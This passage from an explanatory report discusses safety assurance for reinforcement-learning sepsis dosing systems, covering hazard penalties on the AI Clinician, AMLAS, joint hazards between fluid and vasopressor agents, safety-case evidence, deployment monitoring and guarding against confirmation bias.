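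They then made two main changes to the policy. They gave it a new input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, and they added a penalty during training:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \max(|\Delta| - 0.75,\; 0)$$

Here Δ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one change larger than 0.75:

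| Policy | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

This is a large improvement, and a hazard analysis led the researchers to look for the problem. But the modified policy still produced almost three times as many sudden changes as the clinicians. Jia and colleagues could judge that it met the requirement because the requirement was only that changes should be "close to clinician practice", with no figure attached. The limit also misses some abrupt changes, such as a jump between the typical doses at levels 1 and 4 (0.04 and 0.786), which is 0.746 and just under the limit.

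The study's safety case splits the overall claim into one about fluids and one about vasopressors, and develops only the second. That was reasonable for a study of one hazard, but a case divided by drug has no obvious place for harm caused by combining the two.

The evidence on interpretability is also limited. The researchers fitted surrogates that predict whether a patient gets any vasopressor, and found that a score for organ failure mattered most. These surrogates don't account for dose size, so they can't distinguish a cautious first dose from a sudden jump to the maximum.

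Jia and colleagues also designed how doctors would use the policy. A doctor writes down a dose, sees the recommendation, and then decides. This shows how much the recommendation changes the doctor's decision, and keeps an accountable person in charge.

### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts helped define four dangerous decisions. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how full the circulation is:

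| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluids an hour | 53.7% |
| Average blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Average blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 53.8% |
| Average blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of retained fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or more | Maximum fluids | 37.4% |

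The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each dangerous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error, and retrained the policy. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions, the original AI Clinician 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. The retrained policy made 12% fewer than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the original AI.

These counts come from the training data, so they don't show that the improvement would carry over to new patients. Some clinicians' decisions may also have been sensible. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and the data probably included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat them aggressively. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure.

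After the safety changes, the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the changes did not substantially harm performance. Part of the fall reflects the new penalties, but off-policy scores this close to the maximum of 100 are not strong evidence without an effective sample size. The study did not cover AMLAS's data management stage or testing in the field.

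### Hazards that belong to the team

The first dangerous decision in the table above would be a team hazard if separate agents set the two doses. It is defined as giving neither fluids nor a vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure, so nobody could detect it from one agent's dose. The other three decisions each depend on a single drug.

A hazard analysis for a team should therefore apply prompts such as "late" and "incorrect" to the joint dose, and to any messages between the agents. For the dosing agents, this might produce the following:

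| Hazard | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting actions | One agent adds fluids to raise blood pressure while the other cuts the vasopressor to lower it | One shared pressure target, and an alert when the agents work against each other |
| Lost or delayed message | The fluid agent acts on an old message that no vasopressor is running | Timestamps, and no advice when a message is missing or out of date |
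| One agent replaced or retrained | The new vasopressor agent treats low pressure that the fluid agent already treats | Approval for pairs of versions, not single agents |
| Shared blind spot | Both agents rely on a sensor that reads too low | A second measurement from a different device |
| Safe doses that are unsafe together | Each high dose would be acceptable alone | A limit on the joint dose |

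A delayed message can be more dangerous than a lost one, because it still looks valid to the agent that receives it. Estimated mortality was higher when the multi-organ sepsis team worked without communication, which suggests that losing messages can also be harmful.

Two agents are less likely to compensate for each other's mistakes if they share blind spots. If each agent makes a serious error in 1% of decisions and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in one decision out of 10,000. If a faulty sensor they share causes all the errors, both will be wrong in one out of 100. Agents trained on the same records may also share gaps in their training. Festor and colleagues, for example, had not yet included the danger of giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure.

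### A fragment for the two dosing agents

Suppose the developer makes this claim: "When doctors use the agents' advice for adults with sepsis in this intensive-care unit, the joint dose stays within the stated limits." The limits might be:

- no high doses of both drugs at the same time
- at least one drug when average blood pressure is below 55, with more than 20 ml an hour if that drug is fluids
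- no change in vasopressor dose larger than 0.75 in one step

These limits are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones. The claim covers only advice to doctors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but says unsupervised use needs stronger evidence.

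The argument has two parts. The agents rarely propose a pair of doses outside the limits, and doctors stop most of the unsafe pairs that remain. Five kinds of evidence could support it:

| Evidence | What it supports | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of extracted trees | Reviewers can find the conditions that lead to unsafe pairs | The trees leave out an input that the networks use |
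| Joint fidelity on new patients | The trees describe the networks' combined choices | Disagreements are concentrated in critical states, or future patients differ |
| A verified property | The networks stay within the limits throughout a mathematical model | The model groups unlike patients together or gets the agents' timing wrong |
| Retrospective validation | The networks stay within the limits on real patients' readings | The agents' own doses would lead to states missing from the records |
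| A user test | Doctors notice and correct unsafe pairs | Doctors are busier on the ward, or come to trust the agents too much |

The trees provide the weakest direct support for the claim, because a developer can check the networks' doses against the limits without using the trees. They are more useful for finding hazards. If joint fidelity is 98% over 10,000 decisions, the trees and the networks disagree on 200, and reviewers could examine all of them. If the trees replaced the networks, the developer would have to repeat the other tests on the trees.

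Suppose that in retrospective validation at another hospital, the agents propose no unsafe pair for any of 3,000 patients. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as one patient in 1,000. If doctors stop three-quarters of unsafe proposals, at most about one patient in 4,000 would receive an unsafe pair.

That last step assumes that doctors are as good at spotting the agents' real mistakes as they were at spotting the ones in the test. A faulty blood pressure sensor could break this assumption by misleading the doctor as well as both agents.

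The dosing team's user test should include cases where only one of the two doses is unusual, which could show whether doctors check the pair or only the dose that stands out. Nagendran and colleagues used similar cases in their study of AI advice. Their 24 cases included three where both of the AI's doses resembled what clinicians had given, three where only the vasopressor dose did and three where only the fluid dose did.

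A shield that checks every joint dose would support the claim more directly than any evidence in the table. The developer would then need to show that the shield works, receives correct readings and can't be bypassed. None of this would show that patients live longer, which is a separate claim.

### Monitoring after deployment

The assumptions in a safety case can become false after a hospital starts using the system. Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring the most important assumptions, along with the model's inputs and outputs, and deciding in advance what happens when an assumption fails. Their example is a self-driving car that works only in daylight and hands control back to the driver when it gets dark.

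Patients may differ from those in the training data. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* (2026) tested a model that predicts whether patients with septic shock will stabilise soon after starting a vasopressor. At other hospitals, the model ranked patients by their chance of stabilising about as well as before, but the probabilities it gave were less accurate. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the loss of accuracy.

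*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that, in an independent test, a widely used sepsis alert system caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

A partner's behaviour can change too, even if nobody updates the software. A new type of patient may lead the vasopressor agent to choose doses that the fluid agent rarely encountered in training. Doctors are also partners, and if they start accepting the fluid advice but routinely changing the vasopressor dose, the fluid agent is no longer working with the partner it trained with.

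Hospitals could watch for these changes by comparing the trees with the networks. If the two normally disagree on 2% of joint decisions, staff would expect about ten disagreements in a week with 500 decisions. If decisions are independent, 20 or more disagreements would happen by chance in about 0.3% of weeks, or roughly once every six years. Twenty could therefore be a sensible trigger for investigation.

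The following triggers are suggestions:

| What changes | Response |
|---|---|
| Either agent gets a new version | Extract both trees again and repeat the tests on the pair |
| The trees and networks disagree unusually often | Investigate, then extract the trees again |
| Patients' readings or the mix of joint doses shift | Repeat validation on recent patients |
| Doctors often accept only one of the two doses | Test each agent with doctors choosing the other dose |
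| The agents propose a pair outside the limits, or a message fails | Stop the advice on both drugs and hand over to doctors |

The infusions should not switch off when the advice stops, because a sudden loss of vasopressor is one of the hazards the safety case is meant to control. The display should show the current doses, recent changes and the reason for the handover. Jia and colleagues' workflow could help, because doctors who first write down their own dose stay in practice.

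The hospital and the developer also need to decide in advance who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it, as the NHS guidance recommends. The guidance points out that the developer will not always be on site, while hospital staff use the system every day and know how treatment works in practice.

### Guarding against confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may notice mainly the evidence that supports them. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was already a well-known example. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and a public review in 2009 found that many of those involved in the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

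AMLAS's main protection is independent verification. Testers look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent of the developers the testers should be. For a system that doses patients, they should probably work for a different organisation. The simulated vehicle shows why such testing helps, because its problems became clear only when the testers chose difficult starting positions.

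Independent readers can also catch mistakes in the argument itself. In Imrie and colleagues' paper, the codes for reaching the goal and for a collision are swapped in the two formulas. As printed, the goal formula requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a printing error, but the same mistake in a real model check could cause a dangerous system to pass.

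The two medical studies had weaker safeguards. The AI Clinician's developers took part in its safety assessment, and Jia and colleagues set no numerical limit beyond which they would have to conclude that their modified policy had failed. Both studies described their methods in enough detail for outsiders to see these weaknesses, which is also an important safeguard.

For the dosing team, the developer should set the limits and pass marks before testing starts. Outside reviewers should then get access to both agents and try to violate each assumption in the safety case, for example by delaying messages, feeding both agents the same wrong reading or pairing versions that never trained together. They should also be free to add hazards to the list, because even a fully independent test will miss any that aren't on it.
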